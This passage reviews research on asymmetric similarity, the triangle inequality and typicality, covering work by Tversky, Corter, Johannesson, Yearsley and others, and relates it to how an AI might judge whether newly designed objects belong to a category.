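Corter therefore changed the density experimentally. In the first of six experiments, two groups rated sets of 12 ellipses. Nine ellipses were the same in both sets. The other three were near-copies of one target ellipse in the first group's set and of a different target in the second group's. If density matters, each target should have seemed less similar to the other ellipses when the set included its near-copies. About 50 students took part, and similar numbers rated schematic faces and letter-like figures in two more experiments. None of the three experiments showed the effect, and the differences all went slightly in the opposite direction. Density also had no reliable effect on how often people mistook two figures for the same one.

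Density did matter when people had to name a single letter. People shown a C called it an E 29% of the time if the set of possible letters included F and P, which look like E, but 40% of the time if it included Q and U instead. Corter concluded that density affects which response people choose but is not an important influence on similarity itself. If so, adding many near-duplicates to a collection should not change how similar people find the original objects. Density is therefore a poor explanation for the asymmetries in Tversky's ratings.

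### Distance plus a bias for each item

Density is only one possible source of bias. Eric Holman published a more general model in 1979, which Nosofsky called the additive similarity and bias model in a 1991 review. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, writes it as

$$p(i,j) = F\big[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)\big].$$

In this formula, $p(i,j)$ is the observed similarity of $i$ to $j$, such as a rating or a rate of confusion. The function $s$ is symmetric, $r(i)$ is the bias of $i$ as the subject, $c(j)$ is the bias of $j$ as the referent, and $F$ is any increasing function. Krumhansl's model has this form, and its biases come from density.

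A bias can come from rewards rather than from how things look or sound. Nosofsky's review includes an experiment that rewarded people for underestimating how loud sounds were. Such rewards can make the confusions asymmetric even if the sounds seem no different.

Nosofsky noted that Tversky's model is closely related to this one, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose $f$ is additive, so that the weight of a set is the sum of the weights of its features, and fixed, so that those weights are the same in every comparison. Let $A \triangle B$ be the set of features that exactly one of the two things has. Then

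$$f(A\cap B) = \tfrac12\big[f(A)+f(B)-f(A\triangle B)\big],$$

$$f(A-B) = \tfrac12\big[f(A\triangle B)+f(A)-f(B)\big],$$

$$f(B-A) = \tfrac12\big[f(A\triangle B)+f(B)-f(A)\big].$$

Substituting these into the contrast model gives

$$S(a,b) = -\frac{\theta+\alpha+\beta}{2}\,f(A\triangle B) + \frac{\theta-\alpha+\beta}{2}\,f(A) + \frac{\theta+\alpha-\beta}{2}\,f(B).$$

The first term is a negative constant times a distance, and the other two are biases that each depend on a single item. For the trains, the constant is −1 and the biases are $0.2f(A)$ and $0.8f(B)$. The similarity of the toy to the real train is $-3 + 0.8 + 5.6 = 3.4$, and the similarity of the real train to the toy is $-3 + 1.4 + 3.2 = 1.6$, as before.

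The distance $f(A\triangle B)$ is a metric if every feature has a positive weight and different things have different sets of features. It obeys the triangle inequality because any feature that distinguishes $a$ from $c$ must also distinguish $b$ from either $a$ or $c$.

Asymmetric ratings therefore refute distance alone but not distance plus bias, because the additive contrast model is itself a model of that kind. The asymmetry comes entirely from the biases:

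$$S(a,b) - S(b,a) = (\alpha-\beta)\big[f(B)-f(A)\big].$$

When the question has no direction, a metric can represent even the biases. Tversky cites a theorem by Sattath that any contrast model with $\alpha=\beta$ and an additive $f$ is equivalent to a constant minus the weight of the distinctive features, measured on a new scale. We can illustrate this by giving each item a private feature, with a larger weight for less prominent items. For the trains with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the toy's private feature can have weight 2 and the real train's 0.5. Their distance is then $3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5$, and subtracting it from 8 gives the original similarity of 2.5. This works except when a thing is compared with itself. Researchers who want to place burritos in a metric space therefore have a reason to ask how similar two burritos are to each other, rather than how similar one is to the other.

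The equivalence depends on fixed weights. Tversky's experiments showed that changing the other items on display can change which features matter, and new weights produce a new distance.

### A test for distance plus bias

Ratings of three items can test whether biases explain the asymmetry. If similarity is a symmetric part plus the two biases, then

$$S(a,b)+S(b,c)+S(c,a) = S(a,c)+S(c,b)+S(b,a).$$

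Each side contains each pair's symmetric part once and each item's two biases once, so the sums must be equal. Any difference between the sums is asymmetry that item biases can't explain.

This version of the test applies when $F$ leaves the sum unchanged. If biases multiply similarity instead, the products of the three numbers must be equal. A weaker test works for any increasing $F$, because the biases rank all the items in a single order. Under the model, people can't consistently rate $a$ as more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$, $b$ as more similar to $c$ than the reverse, and $c$ as more similar to $a$ than the reverse.

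Tversky's alternative to the contrast model fails the test with sums. This ratio model is

$$S(a,b)=\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)}.$$

Suppose we compare the toy train, the real train and a third object in a cycle. The third object has seven features and shares two of them with the toy. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, the two similarities that involve the toy add up to 1.18 in one direction around the cycle and 1.06 in the other. The real train and the third object have the same number of features, so their similarity is the same in both directions and adds the same amount to each sum.

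Human judgments would also fail if reversing a comparison changed which features people considered. Tversky observes that "a man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that trees have a life history. Aguilar and Medin similarly raise the possibility that comparing North Korea with China brings communism to mind, while the reverse comparison brings to mind hostility towards the United States.

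Tversky and Gati's ratings allow a small test, because they include every pairing of the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel. The similarities of the United States to the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union to Israel, and Israel to the United States add up to about 19.9. In the opposite direction, they add up to about 19.6. The sums are close, but the test is weak because the asymmetries of the 21 pairs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.66, and three unrelated asymmetries of that size would produce a gap this small about a fifth of the time.

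Corter's letter-naming data allow a rough test of the version with products. People shown an E called it F 15.0% of the time, people shown an F called it H 9.0% of the time, and people shown an H called it E 7.0% of the time. The product of these rates is 0.00095, close to the product in the opposite direction, 0.00113. But replacing H with P gives products of 0.00045 and 0.00130. This larger difference counts against the model, although the smallest rate in the calculation is only 2.7% and is based on a few answers.

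Johannesson fitted models to whole data sets. In new experiments, six people rated nine countries in both orders and eight people rated nine colours. The other data came from earlier studies of confusions. The additive model in the table has two biases per item and no further transformation. The prominence model gives each item one number, its prominence, and multiplies symmetric similarity by the referent's prominence divided by the subject's. The table's entries are average relative errors, so lower is better.

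| Data | Average of the two orders | Additive biases | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of countries | .154 | .049 | .043 |
| Ratings of colours | .216 | .047 | .033 |
| Misidentified colours | .310 | .093 | .061 |
| Confused Morse signals | .174 | .088 | .053 |

Additive biases cut the error for countries by about two thirds. Some reduction would occur even if the asymmetries were random, because extra parameters always improve the fit. The nine countries form 36 pairs, and their biases can fit eight independent differences, so they would remove roughly 8/36, or 22%, of random squared asymmetry. For the 36 Morse signals, biases would remove less than 6% of random squared asymmetry, but they cut the error by about half.

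The comparison with the average of the two orders is somewhat unfair, though. Johannesson's fitting procedure minimized squared errors relative to the observed values, which averaging doesn't do. If someone gives ratings of 2 and 6, the average is 4 and the squared relative errors add up to 1.11. A prediction of 2.4 for both orders is also symmetric, but reduces the total to 0.40. So part of the improvement may come from better symmetric predictions.

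These fits support symmetric similarity plus bias, which is a weaker claim than distance plus bias. Johannesson's procedure set a similarity for each pair directly, without placing the items in a space, so it did not test whether the symmetric part obeys the triangle inequality. Johannesson also notes that Nosofsky found cases where item biases can't account for the asymmetry.

The fitted prominences don't always match what researchers would expect. Pure red did not have the highest prominence among Johannesson's nine colours. If focal colours were the most prominent, as Rosch's work on reference points suggests, prominence would have been highest for pure red and fallen on either side of it.

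### Direction and typicality

Tversky extended the contrast model from pairs to categories. For a category $K$ with $n$ members, the typicality of $a$ is

$$P(a,K) = p_n\left(\lambda\sum_{b\in K} f(A\cap B) - \sum_{b\in K}\big[f(A-B)+f(B-A)\big]\right),$$

where $p_n$ adjusts for the size of the category and $\lambda$ sets how much shared features count relative to distinctive ones. When $p_n = 1/n$, this is the average similarity of $a$ to the members of the category, with $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\theta = \lambda$. When $\lambda$ is very large, only shared features matter, and counting them gives Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score.

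The choice of $\lambda$ affects the typicality score of the poisoned burrito. Suppose a candidate has all the features of an ordinary burrito plus a feature $x$, containing ricin, that no member of the category has. With $p_n = 1/n$, Tversky's formula lowers the candidate's typicality by $f(x)$. A score that counts only features shared with the other members doesn't lower it at all. A conservative concept based on features therefore has to subtract for distinctive features.

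Tversky's formula treats the candidate's extra features and its missing ones alike, so the order of comparison doesn't affect the result. But anyone who asks people to compare a candidate with known burritos has to choose an order. With the values from the train example, ricin lowers similarity by $0.8f(x)$ if people are asked how similar the candidate is to ordinary burritos, but by only $0.2f(x)$ if they are asked how similar ordinary burritos are to the candidate. The first wording is safer in theory, though Aguilar and Medin's results suggest that actual ratings would differ little.

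Averaging also removes much of the asymmetry. Suppose the candidate is always the subject and similarity is distance plus bias. The biases of the known burritos then add the same amount to every candidate's average, so the candidate's own bias is the only bias that can affect the ranking. In the train example, that is the smaller bias, $0.2f(A)$, and the larger one, $0.8f(B)$, has no effect on it.

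If biases multiply similarity instead, as in Johannesson's prominence model, prominent members of the category count for more in the sum. An exemplar model can capture this by weighting each stored instance separately, while the distances remain metric. The candidate's bias is harder to model because it would have to be predicted from the features of a newly designed burrito.

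## What the triangle inequality rules out and what it allows

Even after researchers account for asymmetry with item biases, the remaining symmetric part of similarity could violate the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tversky illustrated this with an example based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close. Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, at least in 1977, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

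### Why the example is not a refutation

If someone rates the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 2, of Cuba and Russia as 3, and of Jamaica and Russia as 9, the ratings violate the triangle inequality, because the detour through Cuba (2 + 3 = 5) is shorter than the direct route (9). Adding 4 to each rating makes the detour 6 + 7 = 13 and the direct route 9 + 4 = 13, so the inequality holds.

If the worst violation of the triangle inequality in a set of ratings is a gap of $k$, adding $k$ to every dissimilarity between different things always removes all the violations, because the detour through a third item grows by $2k$ and the direct route by only $k$. Dissimilarity ratings usually have no natural zero, so the addition is consistent with the data, and a scale from 1 to 20 could just as well have run from 5 to 24.

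Tversky therefore wrote that such examples don't necessarily refute the triangle inequality, but do suggest that it shouldn't be a cornerstone of models of similarity. But the repair shrinks the contrast between the countries, because the constant in the example is nearly as large as the average rating. Jamaica was 4.5 times as far from Russia as from Cuba, and is now only about twice as far.

### A metric that fits every ranking

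The general result is even more permissive. Take any symmetric table of distances in which each thing is at distance 0 from itself and every other entry lies between 1 and 2. For three different things $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$d(a,b) + d(b,c) \ge 1 + 1 = 2 \ge d(a,c).$$

If two of the three are the same thing, the inequality holds trivially. Every such table is therefore a metric, whatever its entries are.

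Typicality rankings fit easily into a table of this kind. Give each category $K$ a point $p_K$ of its own, separate from the points for its instances. If people have ranked $n$ instances from 1 (most typical) to $n$, set

$$d(p_K, i) = 1 + \frac{\text{rank of } i \text{ in } K}{n}.$$

All these distances lie between 1 and 2. The remaining distances in the table, such as the distance from a hammer to a saw, can be any numbers in the same range. The result is a metric in which distance from the category point reproduces every ranking exactly, for any finite number of categories.

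An item can belong to several categories without violating the triangle inequality. In Uyeda and Mandler's norms, a hammer averages 1.52 as a carpenter's tool and 5.86 as a weapon, where 1 is the best rating and 7 the worst. If the seven-point scale is rescaled to run from 1 to 2, the hammer is 1.09 from the tool point and 1.81 from the weapon point. These ratings don't determine the distances between instances, so the same table of distances can also match the order of people's symmetric similarity judgments.

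The construction does assume one ranking per category. If people rank birds differently in different contexts, a single bird point can't match both rankings.

Requiring the points to lie in Euclidean space rules out little by itself. Compressing the distances into a narrow enough range just above 1, without changing their order, lets $n$ points fit in $n-1$ dimensions. The points then form a slightly distorted version of the figure in which all points are equally far apart, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four.

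### Assumptions that can fail

A metric model is informative about people only with further assumptions, the most familiar being a limit on the number of dimensions. Twenty fruits form 190 pairs. In two dimensions, the fruits have 40 coordinates, but shifting or rotating the whole map leaves the distances unchanged. This removes three degrees of freedom, so 37 numbers have to account for 190 distances. In 19 dimensions, the same calculation leaves 190 numbers for the 190 distances.

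A second assumption ties the category's point to its instances. If the point is their average in a Euclidean space, the most typical instance must be the one with the smallest total squared distance to the others. People's similarity ratings then determine a predicted typicality ranking, which their typicality ratings can contradict. This makes it informative that Rosch and Mervis found items with high family resemblance scores near the centre of their spaces.

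Using one distance for both kinds of judgment adds content only when combined with such a rule. Without the rule, the squeezed table has separate entries for "hammer and saw" and "hammer and tools", and neither entry constrains the other.

For an AI that makes things, the most important assumption is that the model predicts ratings for new instances. If we add a new burrito to the squeezed table, its distance from the burrito point can be anything from 1 to 2, so the metric allows it to be the best or the worst example anyone has seen.

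The triangle inequality can be very informative about new instances when small distances mean something. If a candidate $x$ is close to a known burrito $b$, then

$$|d(x,p_K) - d(b,p_K)| \le d(x,b),$$

so its typicality can't be far from that of $b$. This rules out a sudden jump from ordinary to bizarre. But in the squeezed table no two different things are closer than 1, and distances to the category point never differ by more than 1, so the guarantee is empty. In a space where it isn't empty, a burrito with a trace of ricin must be far from the safe one it was copied from if people who know about the ricin judge it much less typical.

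### Differences on two dimensions at once

The spaces in prototype and exemplar models usually have a property that psychologists call segmental additivity, which the squeezed table lacks. Any two points $a$ and $c$ are joined by a path along which distances add up, so every point $m$ on the path satisfies $d(a,m) + d(m,c) = d(a,c)$. This holds for city-block distance, Euclidean distance and every other Minkowski distance with an exponent of at least 1.

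Together with the triangle inequality, it has consequences that no added constant can hide. Imagine house plants that differ in leaf length and pot size. Plant $a$ has short leaves and a small pot, and plant $c$ has long leaves and a large pot. Plant $b$ has the long leaves of $c$ and the small pot of $a$. Plant $m$ is halfway between $a$ and $c$ in both respects and lies on the straight line between them. Then

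$$d(a,m) + d(m,c) = d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c).$$

So $m$ can't be further from both $a$ and $c$ than $b$ is. A researcher can check this by asking only which pairs are more dissimilar, and adding a constant to all the dissimilarities doesn't change their order.

Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, proposed that people violate the triangle inequality when the dimensions are separable, meaning easy to consider one at a time. According to their coincidence hypothesis, things that differ on two such dimensions seem more dissimilar than their differences on each dimension alone would allow. Plant $b$ has the same pot as $a$ and the same leaves as $c$, while plant $m$ has neither the pot nor the leaves of $a$ or $c$.

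Tversky and Gati used house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms in their studies. They collected judgments of similarity and dissimilarity, and also studied classification, inference and recognition errors. All the studies supported the hypothesis. The effect depended on how separable the dimensions were, how obvious the dimensional structure was, and how easily people could tell apart the levels on each dimension. They concluded that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity can't both hold for separable attributes.

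So we have to choose which to give up. Suppose $a$ and $c$ differ by 1 on each dimension. Four ways of combining the differences give these distances.

| Rule | $a$ to $b$, and $b$ to $c$ | $a$ to $m$, and $m$ to $c$ | $a$ to $c$ | Triangle inequality | Segmental additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ($r=2$) | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | Holds | Holds |
| City-block ($r=1$) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Holds | Holds |
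| Minkowski formula with $r=\tfrac12$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | Fails | Holds |
| Sum of the square roots of the differences | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | Holds | Fails |

The last two rules both put $m$ further from $a$ and $c$ than $b$ is, as the coincidence hypothesis requires. They also rank all pairs in the same order, since each distance in the third row is the square of the one below it, but only the last rule is a metric. The results therefore count strongly against the standard spaces for separable dimensions, but they don't rule out other metrics.

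The standard spaces err in an unhelpful direction for a conservative concept. A screwdriver might have a shaft that is a little too short and a handle that is a little too wide. If the coincidence effect carries over from pairs of things to typicality, a model fitted to one difference at a time would underestimate how odd the combination seems, and might accept it.

*REFRESH*, a model of how people learn to favour certain dimensions, offers one possible explanation for such effects. Before training, the points equally similar to a given point form a circle, and similarity obeys the triangle inequality. The model then learns from categories that vary mainly along one dimension or the other, and averages the expectations it has formed from them. With some training sets, the circle becomes the diamond of city-block distance, which still obeys the inequality. Depending on the amount and kind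 of training, the model can also go beyond this and violate the inequality.

Other assumptions of coordinate models have failed too. Gati and Tversky (1982), in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, collected similarity judgments of forms and figures from 244 high school and undergraduate students. Adding the same new element to both figures made them more similar. In a coordinate space, the addition should have made no difference, because both figures have the same value on the new dimension. The contrast model predicts the increase because the figures gain a shared feature. Differences in quantitative attributes also amplified differences in qualitative ones, which violates the assumption that each dimension contributes separately to the total distance.

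### A metric without additive segments

Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, replied to Tversky and Gati by keeping the metric and dropping segmental additivity. They started from Shepard's exponential law and represented each thing by a list of its similarities to every other thing. These lists behave like vectors in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and the similarity of two things is the inner product of their vectors. A similarity function that can be written as an inner product like this is called a kernel.

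Everything has a similarity of 1 to itself, so all the vectors have length 1. The ordinary distance between the ends of two vectors is then

$$D(a,b) = \sqrt{s(a,a) + s(b,b) - 2s(a,b)} = \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-d(a,b)}}.$$

Things 1 unit apart in the original space are 1.12 apart in the new one, and things 2 units apart are 1.32 apart. Two steps of 1.12 total 2.24, much more than 1.32, so the lengths of segments no longer add up. The new distance also never exceeds $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. Jäkel and colleagues find this bound psychologically appealing, and it fits the intuition that a burrito isn't noticeably more different from a galaxy than from a glacier.

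However, the new distance always rises with the old one, so it leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. If $m$ is closer to $a$ than $b$ is in the original space, it stays closer. A kernel built on Euclidean distance therefore can't reproduce a coincidence effect in the order of people's judgments, but one built on the sum of square roots can, and it still gives a metric. So the reply shows that a bounded metric without additive segments is natural, but whether such a metric can match the order of people's judgments still depends on the original distance.

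### When similarities multiply

Most studies collect similarity, not dissimilarity, and testing the triangle inequality on similarity requires a formula that connects the two. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used the exponential law. If $s = e^{-d}$, the inequality $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$ becomes

$$s(a,c) \ge s(a,b)\,s(b,c).$$

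If Jamaica and Cuba have a similarity of 0.6, and so do Cuba and Russia, then Jamaica and Russia must have a similarity of at least 0.36.

The researchers recruited 431 people online and randomly assigned them to 19 triplets of countries or 21 triplets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork. They chose each triplet so that two pairs would seem similar and the third would not. People rated every pair from 1 to 9. The researchers removed people who used the scale in extreme ways, which left 191 for the countries and 197 for the other things, and converted the remaining ratings to similarities from 0 to 1.

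Then they counted how many people violated the inequality on each triplet and tested whether the share was significantly higher than 25%. The share was significantly higher for 4 of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 others. About one in twenty triplets should pass by chance.

| Triplet (the middle item links the other two) | Share of people who violated the inequality | Significantly above 25%? |
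|---|---|---|
| Razor, knife, fork | 59.4% | Yes |
| Feather, fur, bear | 54.3% | Yes |
| India, Pakistan, Iran | 49.7% | Yes |
| Jamaica, Cuba, Russia | 41.4% | Yes |
| Mexico, USA, Canada | 39.3% | Yes |
| Albania, Greece, Italy | 28.3% | No |
| Australia, UK, Zimbabwe | 7.9% | No |
| Mule, negotiator, counsellor | 7.6% | No |

The 25% figure is the violation rate for someone who picks ratings at random, since 184 of the 729 possible combinations of three ratings violate the inequality. Yearsley and colleagues call it a conservative estimate of the error rate, but people whose true ratings obey the inequality can exceed it by making small errors. Suppose someone's true ratings are 5, 5 and 3, which become similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 and satisfy the inequality with no margin. If each rating is equally likely to be one point too low, correct or one point too high, 13 of the 27 possible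 outcomes (48%) violate the inequality.

Only two triplets had a violation rate above half, and only one of them (razor, knife and fork) was clearly above it. No country triplet reached half. A rate of 40% could come from a minority of people whose similarities really break the inequality, or from people who are close to the limit and slightly inconsistent. The study can't separate these possibilities because each person rated each pair only once. The triplets differed consistently in how strongly people violated the inequality, with reliabilities of .70 for countries and .84 for the rest, but both explanations predict that.

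The researchers also repeated the analysis without answers that gave either of the two supposedly similar pairs a 1, the bottom of the scale. A rating of 1 sets the pair's similarity to 0, which makes a violation impossible. Leaving out these answers raised the chance rate to 33%. Violations were then significant for 14 of the 21 general triplets. They were significant for only 3 of the 19 country triplets, which was no longer significantly more than chance would produce.

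The reanalysis kept the opposite cases, in which the dissimilar pair gets a 1. A rating of 1 corresponds to a similarity of 0, which means an infinite distance under the exponential law. Anyone who gives Jamaica and Russia a 1 and both other pairs at least a 2 therefore violates the inequality. These cases make up 64 of the 184 violating combinations.

Whether ratings violate the inequality can thus depend on how they are converted to similarities. Ratings of 3, 3 and 1 become 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which violate it. Dividing each rating by 9 would instead give 0.33, 0.33 and 0.11, which do not. If the scale from 1 to 9 ran from a similarity of 0.25 to one of 0.5, no ratings of different things could violate the inequality, because the largest possible product, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, would equal the smallest possible similarity. The same effect occurs in the squeezed table, with addition in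 place of multiplication.

Yearsley and colleagues defend their conversion by arguing that some pairs of things have zero similarity, and that they know of no evidence against equal steps on the scale. Those are reasonable assumptions for a rating task, but the finding depends on them. *Networks of Emotion Concepts* avoids the problem by looking only for the triplets of emotions with the most unbalanced similarities, rather than identifying violations, because similarity can be converted to distance in more than one way.

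Many violations of the exponential version would disappear if similarity followed a Gaussian curve, $s = e^{-d^2}$. If two pairs each have a similarity of 0.5, the third pair needs a similarity of at least 0.06 under the Gaussian curve, compared with 0.25 under the exponential law. Yearsley and colleagues reply that researchers have found Gaussian curves mainly when people train for a long time on things that are easy to confuse, unlike a razor and a fork.

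Even a well-established violation for razors and forks would not show how common violations are, because the researchers picked triplets likely to produce them. They cite a 2011 study by Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms in which at most 0.13% of cases broke the triangle inequality. That study derived similarity from lists of features rather than direct ratings. The total weight of the features that distinguish two things is a metric, so a low rate is less surprising there than it would be with ratings.

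### Angles between countries

Yearsley and colleagues wanted to test a similarity model that Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood published in 2013. The model uses the mathematics of quantum theory but none of the physics. Each concept is a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and concepts that people know more about can have more dimensions. A vector represents the person's state of mind. To compare two concepts, the model projects the vector onto the first subspace and then projects the result onto the second. The similarity is the squared length of the resulting vector.

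When the concepts are lines and the starting vector is suitably neutral, similarity depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the lines, as $\cos^2\theta$. For example, if one axis represents communism and a perpendicular axis represents being in the Caribbean, Russia could lie 10° from the first, Jamaica 10° from the second, and Cuba halfway between the two countries. Cuba is then 35° from each of the others, with a similarity of 0.67, while Russia and Jamaica are 70° apart, with a similarity of 0.12. The multiplicative inequality requires at least 0.45 for Russia and Jamaica, so even this simple two-axis model predicts a violation.

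But angles between lines are a metric. In this picture, the angle from Jamaica to Russia is the sum of the other two, 70° = 35° + 35°. The similarities violate the inequality only because the squared cosine is much flatter than an exponential at small angles. So a violation of the multiplicative inequality is evidence against combining a metric with the exponential law, and a researcher can keep the metric by replacing the law.

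Similarities in the quantum model behave even less like distances when its subspaces have several dimensions and the starting vector is biased toward one subspace. But its developers don't yet know how to determine the right number of dimensions for each concept, so it's hard to use the model to predict how people would compare two particular screwdrivers.

Attention weights could also explain the violations. People might attend to geography when they compare Jamaica with Cuba and to politics when they compare Cuba with Russia. Yearsley and colleagues object that this explains the violations only after the fact unless researchers can predict the weights independently. If the weights change with each comparison, so does the metric, and the triangle inequality applies only to distances within a single metric.

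### A category as the nearest neighbour of its members

Low-dimensional spaces also limit how many things can have the same nearest neighbour. Suppose $a$ is the sole nearest neighbour of both $b$ and $c$ in a plane. Then $b$ and $c$ are further from each other than either is from $a$, so $bc$ is the longest side of the triangle and the angle at $a$ is more than 60°. Six such angles would add up to more than 360°, so $a$ can be the sole nearest neighbour of at most five points.

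On a line, the limit is two. In three dimensions it is 12, as in an icosahedron, where each of the 12 corners is slightly closer to the centre than to any other corner.

This causes difficulties when a set includes the name of a category as well as its members. People may find an apple more closely related to the word "fruit" than to any other fruit, and think the same of a banana, a plum and a fig. If they do this for all of 20 fruits, no map in two or three dimensions can show all these relationships.

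Tversky, Rinott and Newman (1983), in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, turned this idea into a statistic. If $N_i$ is the number of items whose nearest neighbour is item $i$, the centrality of a set of $n+1$ items is the average of $N_i^2$,

$$C = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i N_i^2.$$

When the items form pairs of mutual neighbours, every $N_i$ is 1 and $C = 1$. If 20 fruits all have the word "fruit" as their nearest neighbour, $N$ is 20 for the word, 1 for the fruit closest to it and 0 for the rest, so $C = 401/21$, or about 19. In a plane no $N_i$ can exceed 5, and since the $N_i$ add up to the number of items, $C$ can't exceed 5 either. Tversky and colleagues also worked out how much centrality to expect from points scattered at random, which gives researchers a stricter comparison than the geometric maximum.

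In 1986, Tversky and Hutchinson applied the method to many sets of psychological data. Perceptual data mostly stayed within the limits that low-dimensional spaces impose, but conceptual data often exceeded them. The most striking cases were sets with a central item, such as a category name among its own members. Rodgers and Thompson note in *Seriation and Multidimensional Scaling* that Tversky and Hutchinson averaged the two directions for 39 asymmetric data sets before analysing them. Averaging treats asymmetry as error, so the centrality they found afterwards is a problem for spatial models separate from asymmetry.

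The limit rises quickly with the number of dimensions. If the word "fruit" is at the origin and each axis has two fruits, at 1 and −1, then every fruit is at distance 1 from the word and at least $\sqrt2$ from every other fruit. Ten dimensions are therefore enough for 20 fruits, and a better arrangement needs fewer. The metric axioms alone impose no limit, since they are all satisfied when the word is at distance 1 from every fruit and the fruits are at distance 2 from one another.

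The limit also doesn't apply to every model of typicality. It concerns whether an apple is closer to "fruit" than to a pear, while a typicality ranking depends only on whether an apple is closer to "fruit" than a fig is. A prototype at the centre of a flat map can rank any number of fruits without being the nearest neighbour of most of them, and an exemplar model has no point for the category at all. Tversky and Hutchinson's findings give a reason not to treat a category as one more item on a low-dimensional map, but they don't show that the map misplaces the members.

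### Tests that use only the order of similarities

Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, developed tests that don't require choosing a similarity curve. A person sees a reference item and two others, and picks whichever of the two is more similar to the reference. The method uses repeated answers to estimate which choice is more likely than not, and ignores how much more likely it is.

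Answers of this kind can't test the triangle inequality alone. Victor and colleagues use the function $1 + D/(1+D)$, which turns any positive dissimilarity $D$ into a number between 1 and 2 and keeps the dissimilarities in the same order. If the dissimilarities are symmetric, the result is a metric. They therefore test for symmetry and for two special kinds of metric that restrict the order further.

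Symmetry rules out certain cycles. Suppose people find $x$ closer to $y$ than to $z$, $z$ closer to $x$ than to $y$, and $y$ closer to $z$ than to $x$. A symmetric distance $d$ would have to satisfy $d(x,y) < d(x,z) < d(y,z) < d(x,y)$, which is impossible. Of the eight possible patterns of preference among three items, two are cycles like this one.

The second test is for an ultrametric, in which the items are the tips of a tree and the distance between two tips is the height of the branching point where they meet. For any three items, the two largest pairwise distances must be equal. This structure suits strict hierarchies but has limited ability to represent differences in typicality. If the point representing the category joins the tree above all the members, a robin and a penguin are equally far from it.

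An additive tree is more flexible. Distance is the length of the path along the branches, so a robin can be on a short branch near the bird point and a penguin on a long one. Any number of items can also have the same nearest neighbour. The tree does restrict the distances among any four items. Four items can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and when the two within-pair distances are added for each division, the two largest of the three sums must be equal. Points on a line also satisfy this condition, so data that rule out an additive tree also rule out a one-dimensional space.

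Victor and colleagues tried the tests on simulated answers about 15 items, which allow 1,365 questions. When the answers were reliable, two to four repetitions of each question were enough to recognise symmetric distances, and four were enough to distinguish an ultrametric from the other structures. Additive trees were harder to recognise. When the researchers drew a tree on a plane and measured straight lines across it instead of paths along its branches, the test detected the difference only with at least eight repetitions and very reliable answers.

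Some differences between models of distance do not affect the order of the distances. The researchers placed 13 points along two arms that met at an angle of 150°. An additive tree can reproduce the order of the straight-line distances between these points, so no number of answers could distinguish the two models. The symmetry test can also miss violations, because it examines three items at a time. Four items can form a contradictory cycle even when every three of them are consistent, so a set of items can pass the test on every triplet even though no symmetric distance fits all the answers.

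## How context, goals and compound concepts change typicality

How people rank things by similarity or typicality can change with context, though some of the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A single metric would keep these rankings fixed. If Austria is closer to Sweden than to Hungary, it stays closer whatever other countries are under discussion. Likewise, if a space puts tea nearer than milk to the centre of the beverages, tea should be the better example both in an office and at a truck stop.

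### Austria, Sweden and the third country

Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to a target country. Two groups had Austria as the target, but one of the three choices differed between the groups.

| Third country on the list | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation, the diagnosticity hypothesis, is that people sort the things in front of them into groups, and the features separating the groups then count for more. In the first set, Poland and Hungary were both communist in the 1970s, which leaves Austria with Sweden. In the second, Norway and Sweden are both Nordic, which leaves Austria with Hungary. When other students sorted the four countries into pairs, 60% put Austria with Sweden in the first set and 96% put it with Hungary in the second. Across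 20 such pairs of sets, changing the third country shifted choices in the predicted direction by 9 percentage points on average.

Norway could also have taken choices from Sweden without changing how similar anyone thought Austria and Sweden were. Someone who finds Austria most like a Nordic country has one option on the first list and two on the second. The Nordic share of choices fell by only 9 points, from 49% on the first list to 40% on the second, so this substitution could account for the other 26 of the 35 points that Sweden lost.

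Substitution explains Tversky's results with drawings of faces less well. People chose which of three faces was most similar to a neutral one. When the list had one frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% chose the frowning face. When it had two frowning faces and one smiling one, 20% chose a frowning face. Substitution alone would have left the total share for frowning faces near 44%.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations by asking people to choose one option and then rank all three. If Norway merely takes choices from Sweden, people should still rank Sweden and Hungary in the same order. The table shows the average shift in the direction Tversky predicted, in percentage points.

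| Study | People | Shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Dutch students | 254 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, American online workers | 202 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries, Dutch students | 198 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, American online workers | 201 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Across the four studies, the effect on choices was small but reliable, at 0.23 standard deviations. The effect on rankings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25. The third item did change how people sorted the sets, so the manipulation worked. Evers and Lakens could not explain why the effect appeared in one study of faces but not in the other.

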